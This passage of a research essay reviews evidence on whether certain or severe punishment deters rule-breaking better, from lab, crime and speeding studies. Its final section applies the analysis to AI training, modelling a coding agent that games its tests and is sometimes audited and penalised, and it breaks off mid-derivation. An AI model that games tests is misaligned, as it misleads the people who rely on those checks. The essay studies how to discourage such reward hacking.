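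All this assumes that when he complies, he still sees what a violation would have brought him. Without that feedback, his estimate of the value of violating can't recover while he complies, so a single penalty above b/α keeps him compliant until he tries a violation for some other reason. This is the hot stove effect, and it makes a rare, large penalty look like a much better deterrent.

Speeding tickets offer a rough check on the idea that receiving a penalty matters more than its size. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records covering more than a million cars over several years. After a ticket, drivers sped a third less often and their rate of reoffending fell by 70 percent. A higher fine added little. Both rules predict this, but we would expect it even without them, because a driver who gets a ticket has learned that the camera works. The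 result also comes from drivers who have already paid a fine, so it doesn't show how a large fine affects those who have never received one.

### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, ran the most direct test of the trade-off between certainty and severity. Across four studies, 816 students and online participants had repeated chances to break a rule for money. The American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021) describes the procedure. Participants could earn more by reporting a false result, and in the first stage nobody checked. In the second stage, the researchers said they would check a random sample of answers and fine every false one they found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines and the other faced rare checks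 with large fines, with the same expected fine for both.

Frequent small fines reduced cheating more in every study. The advantage was largest among participants who had cheated most before the checks began. This is expected, because people who tell the truth when nobody checks have no violations to deter.

The advantage also grew as inspections became rarer, and it vanished when Teodorescu and colleagues compared policies with moderate inspection rates. The small-sample rule produces the same pattern. If a person remembers five violations and the expected penalty is 3, the rule predicts that violation rates will differ by 31 percentage points between audit rates of 0.02 and 0.1. At audit rates of 0.5 and 0.7, it predicts that the person will violate about 3 percent of the time in both cases.

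A taste for risk would also produce a gap that narrows as penalties become more frequent, so the pattern alone can't rule out Becker's explanation. But risk seekers seem scarce among participants in such experiments. Friesen used lottery choices to measure the risk preferences of 139 students at the University of Queensland, and found that 83 percent were risk averse and 4 percent were risk seeking. If the participants who faced the two inspection policies were at all similar, too few of them liked risk to explain the result.

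In one condition, participants knew the size of the fine in advance but not how often the researchers would check. Frequent small fines still worked better, even though announcing a large fine should make it more frightening. The American Technion Society attributes this to reliance on small samples, saying that the heavy fine deters at first but the effect soon wears off. The small-sample rule would predict this decline, because an announcement would have its greatest effect before a person has any violations to recall.

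A different explanation is that participants took the announcement as evidence of how often the enforcer checks. Someone who hears of a very large fine might reason that the enforcer relies on it because checks are rare, and so discount the fine before having any experience of it.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested whether people infer the probability of detection from the size of the fine. They put 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take money meant for a charity. That person knew the fine but not the probability of detection, and could earn a bonus by guessing it correctly for each of four possible fines. The average guess hardly changed as the fine rose from 100 to 1,900 points, even though enforcers who could choose the fine tended to pair larger fines with more detection.

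This makes the clue explanation less likely, but the evidence is indirect because the lowest detection probability was 25 percent and each person decided only once whether to take the money.

The experiments also can't show how little severity adds to deterrence, because they compared two policies that differed in both inspection frequency and fine size. They show that trading frequent inspections for larger fines reduces deterrence when inspections are rare. But they can't distinguish the rule under which severity adds nothing above a threshold from the recency rule, under which it adds something.

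According to the American Technion Society account, enforcers who catch fewer than 10 percent of violations can also reduce violations drastically by raising that rate several percentage points. The arithmetic supports a milder claim. With five remembered violations, raising the detection rate from 2 to 5 percent lowers the violation rate from 90 to 77 percent, and raising it to 10 percent lowers the violation rate to 59 percent. These reductions are useful, but they require two and a half times and five times as much checking, respectively.

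### A rare loss that everyone knows about

Participants in those studies had to find out how often the researchers checked. Roth and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which a complete description of the payoffs stayed on the screen. Online workers played a game in groups of four, as a simplified model of behaviour in a pandemic. Each player chose between a reckless option, which paid 1 point with a probability of 0.98 and lost 60 otherwise, and a responsible option. In one condition, the responsible option always paid 0, whatever the other players did. After each of the 60 rounds, players saw the outcomes of both options.

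This is close to schedule A, but with a smaller penalty. Being reckless gains a player 1 but carries a 0.02 probability of a penalty of 61, so the expected penalty is 1.22. Players were reckless 91 percent of the time, and the small-sample rule with five remembered outcomes predicts 90 percent.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 85 percent of players already chose the reckless option in the first round, before they had any experience to recall. Experience can therefore explain only a small part of the high rate. Roth and colleagues conclude that people can underweight a rare loss when it is described to them as well as when they learn about it from experience, depending on how the choice is framed.

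Players had little financial reason to be careful. They received a 1 dollar bonus if their points exceeded a threshold that the computer drew at random between −20 and 20. A player who was always responsible had a 50 percent chance of the bonus, and one who was always reckless had about a 47 percent chance, because he had a 30 percent chance of getting through all 60 rounds without a loss. The difference was worth about three cents. The players couldn't have calculated this, because they didn't know how the threshold worked, but the experiment is still weak evidence about how people respond to penalties they would mind paying.

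Another condition added a guaranteed penalty of 1.2 points to every reckless choice, and 85 percent of choices were responsible. The extra penalty also made recklessness much worse on average, so this condition doesn't compare certainty with severity at the same average penalty.

In a follow-up that dealt with that problem, the reckless option carried a penalty of 1.2 points 95 percent of the time and a bonus of 24 points the rest of the time. This made recklessness slightly better on average than it had been with no enforcement, but players chose the responsible option 60 percent of the time. Most of them could have earned more on average by being reckless, since in this condition one reckless player exposed everyone in the group to the rare loss. Players seem to have responded to how often recklessness turned out badly, which is what matters to someone who relies on a small sample.

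### Punishing the first violations with certainty

People often cite *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) as evidence that mild, frequent punishment works better than severe punishment. Erev and Marx, for instance, use its study of exams this way. The paper includes a simulation, a laboratory experiment and a field study, but only the simulation tests a trade-off between certainty and severity.

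When an enforcer can punish only a few people at once, widespread compliance and widespread violation can both persist. Suppose four people can each save 2 points by violating, the fine is 3 points, and the enforcer can fine one person per round. A lone violator is certain to be fined and would do better by complying. If all four violate, each has a one-in-four chance of being fined, so the average fine is 0.75 points, less than the 2 points saved.

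As a remedy, Erev and colleagues propose committing the enforcer's whole budget to the earliest violations, so that nobody wants to go first. They call this gentle continuous punishment because the fine only has to be slightly larger than the gain.

In the simulation, groups of four virtual people chose 200 times. They sometimes chose at random and otherwise compared the options by combining the average of everything they had seen with the average of a small sample that always included the latest round. One set of runs kept the expected fine at 3 and varied the probability of detection.

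| Probability of detection | Fine | Violations when the enforcer punishes the earliest ones | Violations when the enforcer spreads punishments evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 30 | 54% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 29% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 16% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 11% | 80% |

The third column is a fair comparison of certainty with severity. The enforcer had 200 punishments to give out and never came close to using them all, so the average fine per violation stayed at 3. As detection rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and the fine fell in proportion, violations dropped from 54 to 11 percent. But the researchers built the virtual people to rely on small samples, so the simulation can show what would follow from that habit but can't show that real people have it.

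In the last column, more detection goes with more violation, probably because the enforcer could punish only one person per round. When all four people violate and the enforcer detects nearly all of them, three go unpunished and the average fine per violation is about 0.8. At a detection probability of 0.1, the enforcer seldom detects two people at once, so the limit rarely matters and the fine of 30 averages about 2.6 per violation.

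Punishing every violation from the start also fails to deter people if the budget is small. When the enforcer could punish every early violation but had only 20 punishments for the whole game, the virtual people violated 83 percent of the time. The punishments ran out before the virtual people had learned that violating left them worse off. The violation rate was 32 percent with 60 punishments and 10 percent with 140.

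In the laboratory experiment, 80 students played in groups of four for 200 rounds. They saw two unmarked buttons and didn't know that one stood for breaking a rule. The compliant button gave 1 point, and the other gave 3, or 0 if the violation was punished. The computer punished one violator per round in half of the groups and the first 200 violations in the other half. Students violated 67 percent of the time under the first policy and 8 percent under the second.

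The difference is very large, but the average return on a violation also differed between the conditions, even though the punishment was the same size. Groups under the first policy committed 536 violations on average and received somewhat fewer than 200 punishments, so a violation paid about 1.9 points on average, compared with 1 for complying, and violating was the better choice. Under the second policy, groups committed only 56 violations on average and the computer punished every one, so a violation always paid 0. Someone who weighed every outcome correctly would have behaved in much the same way, so the experiment isn't evidence of underweighting.

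It does show that punishing every violation from the start can lead to fewer punishments overall. The enforcer who did this handed out 56 punishments per group, less than a third as many as the one who rationed them. But this comparison leaves out the cost of detection. The computer detected every violation for free, whereas Becker's enforcer limits audits because detection is the main expense.

The field study took place during final exams in seven university courses. Each exam used two rooms, and the researchers randomly chose one for a small change in procedure. Proctors normally drew a seating map at the start. The map could later support a serious charge of cheating, but drawing it kept them busy when students first began to look around. In the chosen room, they drew the map 50 minutes in, which left them free to use glances and warnings early on.

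Afterwards, students rated how much cheating there had been compared with other exams. The average rating was lower in the changed room in all seven courses, which would happen by chance once in 128 times. But the ratings measured students' impressions rather than actual cheating, and students who felt watched may have assumed that others were behaving. The researchers also didn't change the formal penalty for cheating or measure how often proctors stepped in. Like the laboratory experiment, the study tests early attention and mild, immediate punishment, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the university had made punishment rarer and harsher.

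Punishing every violation is often too expensive, and Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002), in *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement*, suggested a compromise. The enforcer tells the offender at once that he has been seen, and a lottery later decides whether he pays a fine. A person relying on a small sample would then recall many notices and few fines. The notices would deter him only if they were unpleasant enough by themselves to spoil the memory of a successful violation. The scheme saves money only on punishment, because the enforcer still has to detect violations.

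### When people know the odds

Experiments that state the probabilities have mostly found that severity deters more than probability does, or that the mix of the two makes no difference. Friesen had 139 students make 30 compliance decisions each. Every decision had a stated compliance cost, inspection probability and fine, and no two decisions had the same combination. At the end she picked one decision at random and paid students according to what they had chosen.

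Overall, she found that raising the fine deters more than an equivalent increase in inspections. This result comes mainly from the periods in which violating was profitable on average. In those periods, raising the probability of inspection by one percentage point while holding the expected fine constant lowered the probability of compliance by slightly less than one point. Risk-averse people should respond this way, and students who chose more cautiously in the lotteries also complied more.

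The individual comparisons are less consistent. In one set, complying cost 5 dollars and the expected fine was 4 dollars. Thirty-three percent of students complied when the inspection probability was 0.2 and the fine was 20 dollars. Compliance rose to 49 percent with a probability of 0.4 and a fine of 10 dollars, then fell to 17 percent at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. More frequent inspection significantly reduced compliance in six of the ten comparisons between neighbouring schedules where violating cost less on average than complying.

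Schedules A, B and C all make violation a losing choice, so the periods in which the expected fine exceeded the cost are more relevant to them. In those periods, four of the six comparisons showed no significant difference, one favoured severity and one favoured certainty. The comparison that favoured certainty had the largest expected fine relative to the cost, 8 dollars against 4, and compliance rose from 85 to 96 percent as inspections became more frequent.

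Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford had reported a similar result in 2003. In their public goods game, everyone gained from contributions to a common fund, but each player did better by keeping his own money, and players who held back could be punished. As Friesen summarises it, contributions responded more to the severity of the punishment than to its probability. She also describes a 2007 experiment on emissions trading by James Murphy and John Stranlund, in which compliance was the same whether the probability of detection was low or high, when the expected penalty was equal. In an experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety, students also responded more to the size of the fine, but prisoners responded more to the probability of detection.

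### Does the way people learn the odds explain the difference?

Teodorescu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how people learn about enforcement. They argue that economists have favoured severe punishment because their experiments describe the odds and ask for a single choice, while people outside the laboratory face the same enforcer repeatedly. This explanation fits most of the results. Friesen's students faced a new combination of compliance cost, inspection rate and fine in every period, so they had little chance to learn any one schedule from experience. Participants who faced steady inspections had that chance, and they responded more to frequency.

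The players in the pandemic game are an exception, because 85 percent of them took the risk in the first round even though they had a full description in front of them. So a stated probability isn't enough to make people take a rare loss seriously, at least when the stakes are tiny and they know that many more rounds are coming. The players' later choices, and those of other people who could still see a description as they collected outcomes, suggest that repeated feedback matters more than whether the odds are stated.

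The studies also differ in how rare the penalties were. Only one of Friesen's schedules had an inspection probability as low as 0.1, and in the periods where violating lost money on average, the lowest was 0.3. At moderate inspection rates, repeated experience produced no advantage for frequent fines either. The results for moderate probabilities disagree little about penalties that exceed the gain, so much of the apparent conflict may come from comparing rare penalties in one literature with common ones in the other.

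Friesen's clearest evidence for severity comes from periods in which violation paid on average. It may not apply to an enforcer who has already set the expected penalty well above the gain from violation, as in schedules A to C.

How participants are paid could affect their choices in the same direction as how they learn. In Friesen's experiment only one decision counted toward payment, so a student who violated in that period could lose up to 20 dollars at once. When people are paid the total from many small choices, a single fine matters less because they can earn it back. A person who is risk averse about 20 dollars may reasonably be close to risk neutral about a few cents.

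None of these enforcement studies varies only how people learn about the penalty. The closest comparison is from Hertwig and colleagues, who gave students a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 0.1 chance of losing 32. Twice as many students gambled after sampling the outcomes as after reading the odds. This isolates the effect of learning from experience rather than description, but it tests only one combination of probability and loss, so it can't show whether the preferred mix of certainty and severity changes with how people learn.

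A proper test would tell some people the audit rate, let others learn it from experience, and test each group under both schedules A and C. The gain, the expected penalty, the wording, the number of choices and the method of payment would have to stay the same. If how people learn the rate explains the split, only those who learn it from experience should violate much more under A than under C.

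## Does underweighting explain why certainty deters more than severity?

In the laboratory, frequent small fines reduce violations more than rare large ones when checks are rare and people learn about them from experience. Criminologists had long ago reached a similar conclusion about real crime from data on police, courts and prisons. According to the deterrence argument, both results have the same cause.

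### What criminologists found

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, traces the idea to Cesare Beccaria, who wrote more than 250 years ago that certain punishment makes a stronger impression than cruel punishment. After reviewing the modern evidence, Nagin narrowed the claim, concluding that the stronger deterrent is "the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of the ensuing consequences". An offender is punished only if police catch him, a prosecutor charges him, a court convicts him and a judge sentences him. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of these steps, and almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the probability of being caught.

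The best of that evidence comes from cases where police appeared or disappeared for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible police, changed less. In Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half during the high terror alerts of 2002 and 2003, and Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found that crime fell. In Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which some high-crime places got about twice as much patrolling as others. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin also cites a review of nine evaluations of such "hot spots" policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime.

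The evidence on severity is more mixed. In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a tiny drop in offending at 18, when offenders move from the juvenile courts to the harsher adult ones, and it was far from statistically significant. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points once they reached the age of majority, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.

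But two of the five imprisonment studies that Nagin finds convincing did detect deterrence. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two convictions for certain serious or violent felonies ("strikes") faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Tabarrok compared them with people who had one strike and had stood trial for a second, but were convicted of an offence that didn't count as a strike. The group with two strikes had about 20 percent fewer arrests. The other study, a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines, found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked very well, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells".

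Nagin argues that severity has diminishing returns. A short prison sentence deters more than no prison, but adding years to an already long sentence deters little or not at all.

### How secure is the finding?

In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers, the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, describes the chance of being caught as a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". This goes further than Nagin's chapter, which claims that the evidence for certainty is far more convincing and consistent than the evidence for severity. More consistent evidence doesn't imply a larger effect, because a small effect can be consistent and a large one can be hard to measure.

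To test Becker's model or the underweighting explanation, we would want to know whether one percent more certainty deters more than one percent more severity, but the field studies don't measure this. Doubling patrols reduced calls by at most 13 percent, but nobody knows how much it raised a burglar's chance of arrest. The three-strikes law reduced arrests by more, but it required an enormous increase in sentences. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crime was worth. That is a good reason to prefer police to prisons, but it doesn't show that offenders respond less to severity than to certainty, percent for percent.

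The age-of-majority studies also count against both the certainty and the severity of punishment as deterrents, because both rise when an offender moves to the adult courts and the studies find no response. This doesn't contradict Nagin's narrower wording, since a birthday presumably doesn't change the chance that the police catch someone. But, as he points out, his principle then doesn't support making conviction or imprisonment more certain after an arrest.

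Another problem is that the police studies measure responses to sudden changes. Engel (2016), in *A Random Shock Is Not Random Assignment*, tested whether that matters with 144 participants in Hamburg who could take money from one another. Half faced an audit rate of 37.5 percent with a harsher penalty, and half faced 50 percent with a milder one. On average, participants gained nothing by taking money under either schedule. The groups swapped schedules after eight rounds and swapped back after eight more.

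Participants who moved to the more frequent, milder audits stole less often but took more when they did. This change alone doesn't establish that certainty controls how often people steal and severity controls how much, because neither measure differed between the two schedules in the first round, before anyone had experienced either. Over the first eight rounds, one statistical model showed less frequent stealing under the more certain audits, but a second model, which Engel considered more suitable because many participants hardly ever stole, did not.

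This does not clearly show that certainty gains its advantage through experience, because Engel's audits were too common for the small-sample rule to give a firm prediction. Under that rule, someone who recalls three thefts would steal 68 percent of the time with the rarer audits and 50 percent with the more frequent ones. Someone who recalls five would steal 38 and 50 percent of the time, which reverses the order.

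There is also more field evidence that harsher penalties deter. Dušek and Traxler mention two studies. In Benjamin Hansen's study of drunk drivers, stiffer penalties above a second blood-alcohol cutoff reduced reoffending further. In a study by Gehrsitz, adding a licence suspension to fines and penalty points had an additional effect. Still, researchers haven't abandoned the certainty finding. In January 2026, Friehe and colleagues described a prominent view in the literature that apprehension is often the more reliable deterrent. That view fits the evidence, and it is a much weaker claim than "vastly more powerful".

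### What underweighting would have to do

Underweighting can explain why certainty deters crime more than severity does only if three conditions hold. Offenders must learn the risk mainly from outcomes that they or their peers experience. Punishment must be rare enough per offence for underweighting to matter. Underweighting must also reduce the deterrent effect of severity more than that of certainty.

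The small-sample rule predicts that certainty deters more than severity. Years in prison would already outweigh the remembered gains from a few thefts, so adding more years would do nothing, while more arrests would still reduce offending. The rule also predicts Nagin's diminishing returns, because penalties too small to outweigh those gains become more effective as they grow.

Punishment does seem to be rare enough that many young offenders could underweight it. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reported on 1,354 young people from the Philadelphia and Phoenix areas, followed for seven years after a court found them guilty of a serious offence. Those on probation admitted 8.3 offences and had 0.63 arrests a year, or one arrest for every 13 offences. Those sent to an institution admitted 10.9 and had 1.2 arrests, or one for every 9. These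 ratios are rough, since one arrest may cover several offences and people may misreport what they did, but they are close to schedule B's audit rate of 0.1.

Under the rule, someone who faced the lower of these arrest rates and recalled five offences would have a 67 percent chance of offending again. Raising that arrest rate by half would lower the chance to 55 percent.

### Do offenders learn the risk from outcomes?

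Offenders revise their view of the risk from experience. In *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, Lochner (2007) used two surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly and found that young men who committed crimes and got away with them lowered their estimate of the chance of arrest, while those who were arrested raised it.

An arrest only slightly raises offenders' estimates of their risk of being caught. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, used the data on the Philadelphia and Phoenix offenders to estimate that a person arrested after committing one crime rates his risk of arrest 6.3 percent higher than he would have if he had escaped. Loughran and colleagues put the figure at about 5 percent and add that it shrinks in proportion to the number of crimes, so one arrest among ten crimes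 would raise the estimate by only about half a percent.

Any sensible learner would lower their estimate of the risk of punishment after an unpunished crime, so doing this isn't underweighting. Offenders underweight the risk if they choose as if it were lower than it really is, and studies of how beliefs change can't show whether they do.

Anwar and Loughran found that experienced offenders responded less to an arrest, as a Bayesian model predicts. In that model, a person combines each new outcome with everything he already knew. If his existing belief carries as much weight as n observed offences, his estimate of the risk of arrest will be 1/(n + 1) higher after an arrest than after an escape. This is 9 percentage points when n is 10 and 1 point when n is 100. A recency rule with a fixed step size fits badly because it predicts an equally strong response at any stage of a criminal career.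 Reliance on small samples fits better, since a single arrest is less likely to come to mind among a hundred offences than among ten.

It is less clear that offenders' perceptions follow the actual risk of arrest. Early deterrence studies assumed that offenders knew this risk. Lochner found that people thought arrest was more likely where official arrest rates were higher, but that their beliefs didn't respond to neighbourhood conditions. According to Loughran and colleagues, a group's average belief may be close to the truth, but individuals differ widely. Frequent offenders in their data saw less risk than occasional ones, and the gap hadn't closed after three years. Their beliefs should have converged if they were all learning the same arrest rate, but frequent offenders may actually be harder to catch.

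Small samples also don't predict how offending changes with perceived risk. Among these young offenders, offending did not fall as the perceived chance of capture rose from 0 to 30 percent. It fell steadily between 30 and 90 percent, and faster above 90 percent. With five remembered offences, the small-sample rule implies nearly the reverse. Offending would fall by 83 percentage points as the arrest rate rose from 0 to 30 percent, and by only another 17 as it rose from 30 to 90 percent.

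The comparison isn't strict, because the rule concerns how often arrests happen and the interviews recorded what offenders believed. Judging by arrests per offence, offenders who put their risk of arrest between 30 and 90 percent were probably overestimating it several times over. Barron and Yechiam's students also overestimated the risk they faced, yet kept pressing the risky button. So offenders may still have underweighted the risk of arrest in their choices, though not in their stated beliefs.

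But the threshold is a problem for the certainty principle too. If people ignore risks they consider low, raising a perceived risk from 5 to 15 percent won't deter them. Loughran and colleagues found a partial exception. For crimes committed for money, a low perceived risk deterred people more when they were unsure about it, so offenders don't seem to ignore a small risk when it is vague.

### What a speeding ticket teaches

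Dušek and Traxler's study of speeding tickets shows learning from punishment more clearly. In Říčany, a town outside Prague, automatic cameras measure each car's average speed over several hundred metres. The owner gets a ticket if the car is more than 14 km/h above the limit, and above a second cutoff the fine rises from about 40 to 85 dollars. A past ticket doesn't increase later fines or insurance costs, so a driver who already knew how enforcement worked would have no reason to slow down after paying one.

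Drivers slowed down by about the same amount whether the fine was low or high. The higher fine made a clearer difference only on rides where conditions favoured speeding.

The drivers mostly slowed to just below the speed limit, and they slowed down in other camera zones too. This suggests they had not worked out the 14 km/h tolerance. If they had, many would have settled just below it. Dušek and Traxler call this coarse updating. A ticket raises the driver's estimate of the cost of almost any speeding, and the exact size of the fine makes little difference to what the driver learns.

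This is good evidence that people learn about enforcement from their own punishments and pay little attention to the size of the fine. It is weaker evidence that they underweight rare penalties, because the ticket is automatic above the cutoff. Punishment is rare only for a driver who groups those speeds with speeding below the cutoff.

Dušek and Traxler also found no drift back towards speeding two years after a ticket. Under the recency rule, a penalty loses its force after a few dozen unpunished occasions, and a regular commuter passes the cameras many more times than that in two years, so the ticket's effect should have faded. The hot stove effect could explain why someone who stops speeding never relearns that it is safe. But these drivers still broke the limit on a fifth of their rides, mostly at speeds the cameras tolerated, so they kept seeing that mild speeding went unpunished. A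 simpler explanation is that a driver needs to discover a fixed camera only once.

### People whom nobody has punished

Much deterrence works on people who have no punishments to remember. A thief who sees a police officer and walks on has committed no offence, so there is no outcome to learn from. Nagin calls police in this role sentinels and thinks they account for most of the deterrence from policing. Evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others is limited, and faster responses to emergency calls and better detective work do not seem to raise the chance of arrest much.

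The deterrent effect of visible police is a serious problem for the underweighting explanation, because a thief who sees an officer can tell that the chance of arrest is high at that moment without having to learn it from experience. Danish crime rates also rose immediately after the police disappeared. If robbers had been relying on remembered outcomes, robbery should have increased gradually as unpunished robberies accumulated.

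Laws can also deter people who haven't experienced the penalty. The Californians with two strikes had not yet served a third-strike sentence, but they had about a fifth fewer arrests than the comparison group. People who relied only on their own past punishments would not have responded to the threat of that sentence.

One reply is that people learn from their peers. Dušek and Traxler cite two studies in which word of mouth affected compliance, and a burglar with a clean record may well have a friend in prison. But pooling experience gives people a larger sample, which reduces underweighting. Suppose a person draws on five outcomes of his own and five from each of four friends. Under schedule A, the chance of seeing no penalty falls from 90 percent with his own five outcomes to 60 percent with all 25. Under schedule B, it falls from 59 to 7 percent. Severity also regains some of its effect,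 because the size at which a single penalty outweighs all the remembered gains rises from 5 to 25 times the gain.

People can learn from peers about punishments they never received themselves, but this also makes the underweighting milder. It may even lead them to overweight punishment if people talk about arrests more than about uneventful thefts. People may also learn from only a narrow set of peers, since Lochner found that beliefs didn't respond to information from random individuals.

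A better reply might be that people judge their risk by how often they see police, rather than by how often they are punished. Someone who walks through a neighbourhood every night learns how often it is patrolled, whether or not he steals. This would give police a good reason to be visible, since people would see patrols often but experience punishment rarely. But people underweight common events less than rare ones, so the success of visible patrols is not itself evidence of underweighting.

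The sentinel role also complicates what offenders learn from their own arrests. They tend to act on opportunities that look safe and pass up those with a police officer nearby. Their arrest record is therefore a fair guide to the risk of the crimes they commit, but it leaves out the high risks that deterred them. Nagin similarly notes that in official statistics, arrests per reported crime don't measure the risk of the crimes people decided against.

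### Offenders who like risk

Block and Gerety's experiment is the best support for Becker's view that offenders are risk seekers. Prisoners in the experiment, unlike students, responded more to the probability of detection than to the fine. People who end up in prison have taken gambles that most others refuse, so a taste for risk may well be more common among them. Underweighting doesn't easily explain the difference between prisoners and students, because a prisoner couldn't learn the odds in a laboratory game from years of getting away with crimes.

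In *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, Engel and Nagin (2015) tested the explanation directly. They listed three reasons why certainty might deter more than severity: offenders may like risk, care mostly about the present, or fear the stigma of getting caught. Their experiment excluded the last two by design, leaving only the taste for risk.

Severity deterred risk-averse participants more than certainty did, as theory predicts. But risk seekers responded more to certainty than to severity only when sanctions were severe and frequent enough to make the offence a losing choice on average.

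Engel and Nagin treat this as only partial support for the theory. For a simple choice between offending and complying, however, it matches Friesen's prediction that making punishment more certain but less severe can stop a risk seeker only when the offence loses on average. So if most real crimes are profitable on average, a taste for risk won't explain why certainty deters more than severity.

The experiment also provides little evidence for underweighting. If underweighting had been strong, certainty should have deterred risk-averse participants more than severity did, too. Underweighting would be more likely to appear in an experiment with rare sanctions and long experience.

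Testing people on gambles with rare gains would help distinguish a taste for risk from underweighting of rare events. A risk seeker should accept a small chance of a jackpot as readily as a small chance of prison. Students in the sampling experiments mostly took gambles with a rare loss and refused those with a rare gain, as underweighting predicts. Running the same test with active offenders would be more informative than another comparison of fines.

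### Long sentences, arrest and ignorance

People who discount the future care less about the tenth year in prison than the first. If every year is equally unpleasant and a person discounts at a continuous rate r, a sentence of T years is as bad as

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

years served immediately. At 10 percent a year, a ten-year sentence counts as 6.3 years and a twenty-year sentence as 8.6. Doubling the sentence therefore raises the expected penalty by 37 percent, while doubling the chance of serving it raises the expected penalty by 100 percent. At 50 percent a year, doubling the ten-year sentence adds less than 1 percent. Discounting can thus explain why long sentences deter so little and short ones work better, and it needs no error about probabilities.

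Discounting can't explain why frequent small fines deterred more than rare large ones in Teodorescu and colleagues' experiments, because nobody there was facing years in prison. If discounting is responsible for certainty's advantage, the advantage should disappear when punishment is short and immediate, but if underweighting is responsible, it should remain as long as punishment is rare.

In a separate paper on speeding tickets, Dušek and Traxler found no robust difference in later speeding between drivers who got their tickets quickly and those who waited longer. This is a weak test of whether delay matters, and we can learn little from it about prison, because even an impatient person would hardly discount a small fine over a short delay.

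The social consequences of arrest explain Nagin's narrower version of the principle particularly well. Someone who is arrested can lose his job, his standing and his family's respect, whatever sentence follows. Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called this deterrent "fear of arrest". Let q be the probability of arrest, S the harm from these losses and F the harm from the sentence, and suppose for simplicity that every arrest leads to a sentence. The expected penalty is then q(S + F). Raising certainty by one percent raises the whole penalty by one percent, while raising severity by one percent raises only the F part. If S is three times F, certainty has four times the effect.

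A Milwaukee study of domestic violence, described by Loughran and colleagues, gives some direct support to the idea that arrest deters through its social costs. Arrest deterred men who were married and employed, but unmarried and unemployed men became more violent after it. Underweighting gives no reason to expect that difference. Social costs would also explain why apprehension should matter more than later steps such as conviction and imprisonment. NIJ says there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. But according to Nagin's chapter, the research doesn't address mandatory imprisonment, which isn't the same as finding no effect.

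If social consequences explain why certainty deters more than severity, certainty should lose that advantage when nobody else learns about the punishment. Laboratory fines and speeding tickets sent by post are nearly private, and for both, whether or how often people were punished mattered more than the amount. So social consequences can't be the whole explanation, even if they are a large part of it for serious crime.

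Offenders may also respond little to severity because they don't know what the penalties are. NIJ gives this as one reason tougher sentencing laws fail. Friehe and colleagues describe the opposite case, where authorities announce penalties but hide how closely they monitor. Both can be true, since a fine on a railway poster is easier to find out than the sentence for a particular grade of burglary.

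Dušek and Traxler describe a French reform that set minimum sentences for people who committed exactly the same type of crime again. In a 2019 study, Philippe found that only offenders who had had a chance to learn the scope of the rule responded, by committing fewer crimes of that type. Severity therefore deterred people once they understood the penalty. If ignorance is the problem, explaining the penalty should have a lasting effect, but if people rely on small samples, the effect should fade as they commit further offences without being caught.

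### How much of the finding can underweighting explain?

None of these studies measures how much of certainty's greater deterrent effect is due to underweighting, so any answer is a judgement. Most of the evidence for that effect comes from research on policing, and underweighting explains little of it, because people respond to officers they can see and do so too quickly to have learned from a series of punishments.

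Underweighting is more useful for explaining why long sentences have a weak effect. Someone who has committed many crimes without going to prison may ignore an extra ten years because prison seldom comes to mind. But discounting, social costs and ignorance of the penalties predict the same weak effect, and each has its own evidence. All of these explanations also have limits, because the three-strikes law's severity did deter people who had good reason to know about it, reducing arrests by 20 percent.

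The explanation is most convincing for small offences that people commit repeatedly, such as riding without a ticket. Shame and long sentences hardly matter for these offences, and the offender has many past outcomes to remember, most of them good for the offender. These offences also most closely resemble the laboratory experiments. For burglary or robbery, underweighting is probably one cause among several, and certainty would likely deter more than severity even without it.

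## What a policy gradient does with a penalty that seldom appears

The training argument assumes that a policy in training underweights a rare penalty as people do. The simplest way to test this is to reduce the coding agent to one choice. It games the tests with probability p and otherwise repairs the function honestly. A single adjustable number θ, called a logit, sets that probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

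The agent games the tests half the time at θ = 0, and more often as θ increases. The reward is 0 for an honest repair, 1 for gaming the tests unpunished, and 1 − P for gaming them and being punished.

### The expected update

A policy gradient moves θ by the payoff of each rollout times the rate at which θ changes the log-probability of what the policy did. That rate is 1 − p for a violation and −p for an honest repair. A violation with payoff R therefore moves θ by η(1 − p)R, where the step size η sets how far one rollout can shift the weights. An honest repair pays 0 and leaves θ alone. Violations happen with probability p and pay b − qP on average, so the expected change in θ per rollout is η times

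p(1 − p)(b − qP).

The audit rate and the penalty enter this formula only as their product. Schedules A, B and C all give −2p(1 − p), so on average they push equally hard against violation. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that, for a choice between two actions, the random draws of actions and rewards don't bias the update, which on average favours the action with the higher mean reward.

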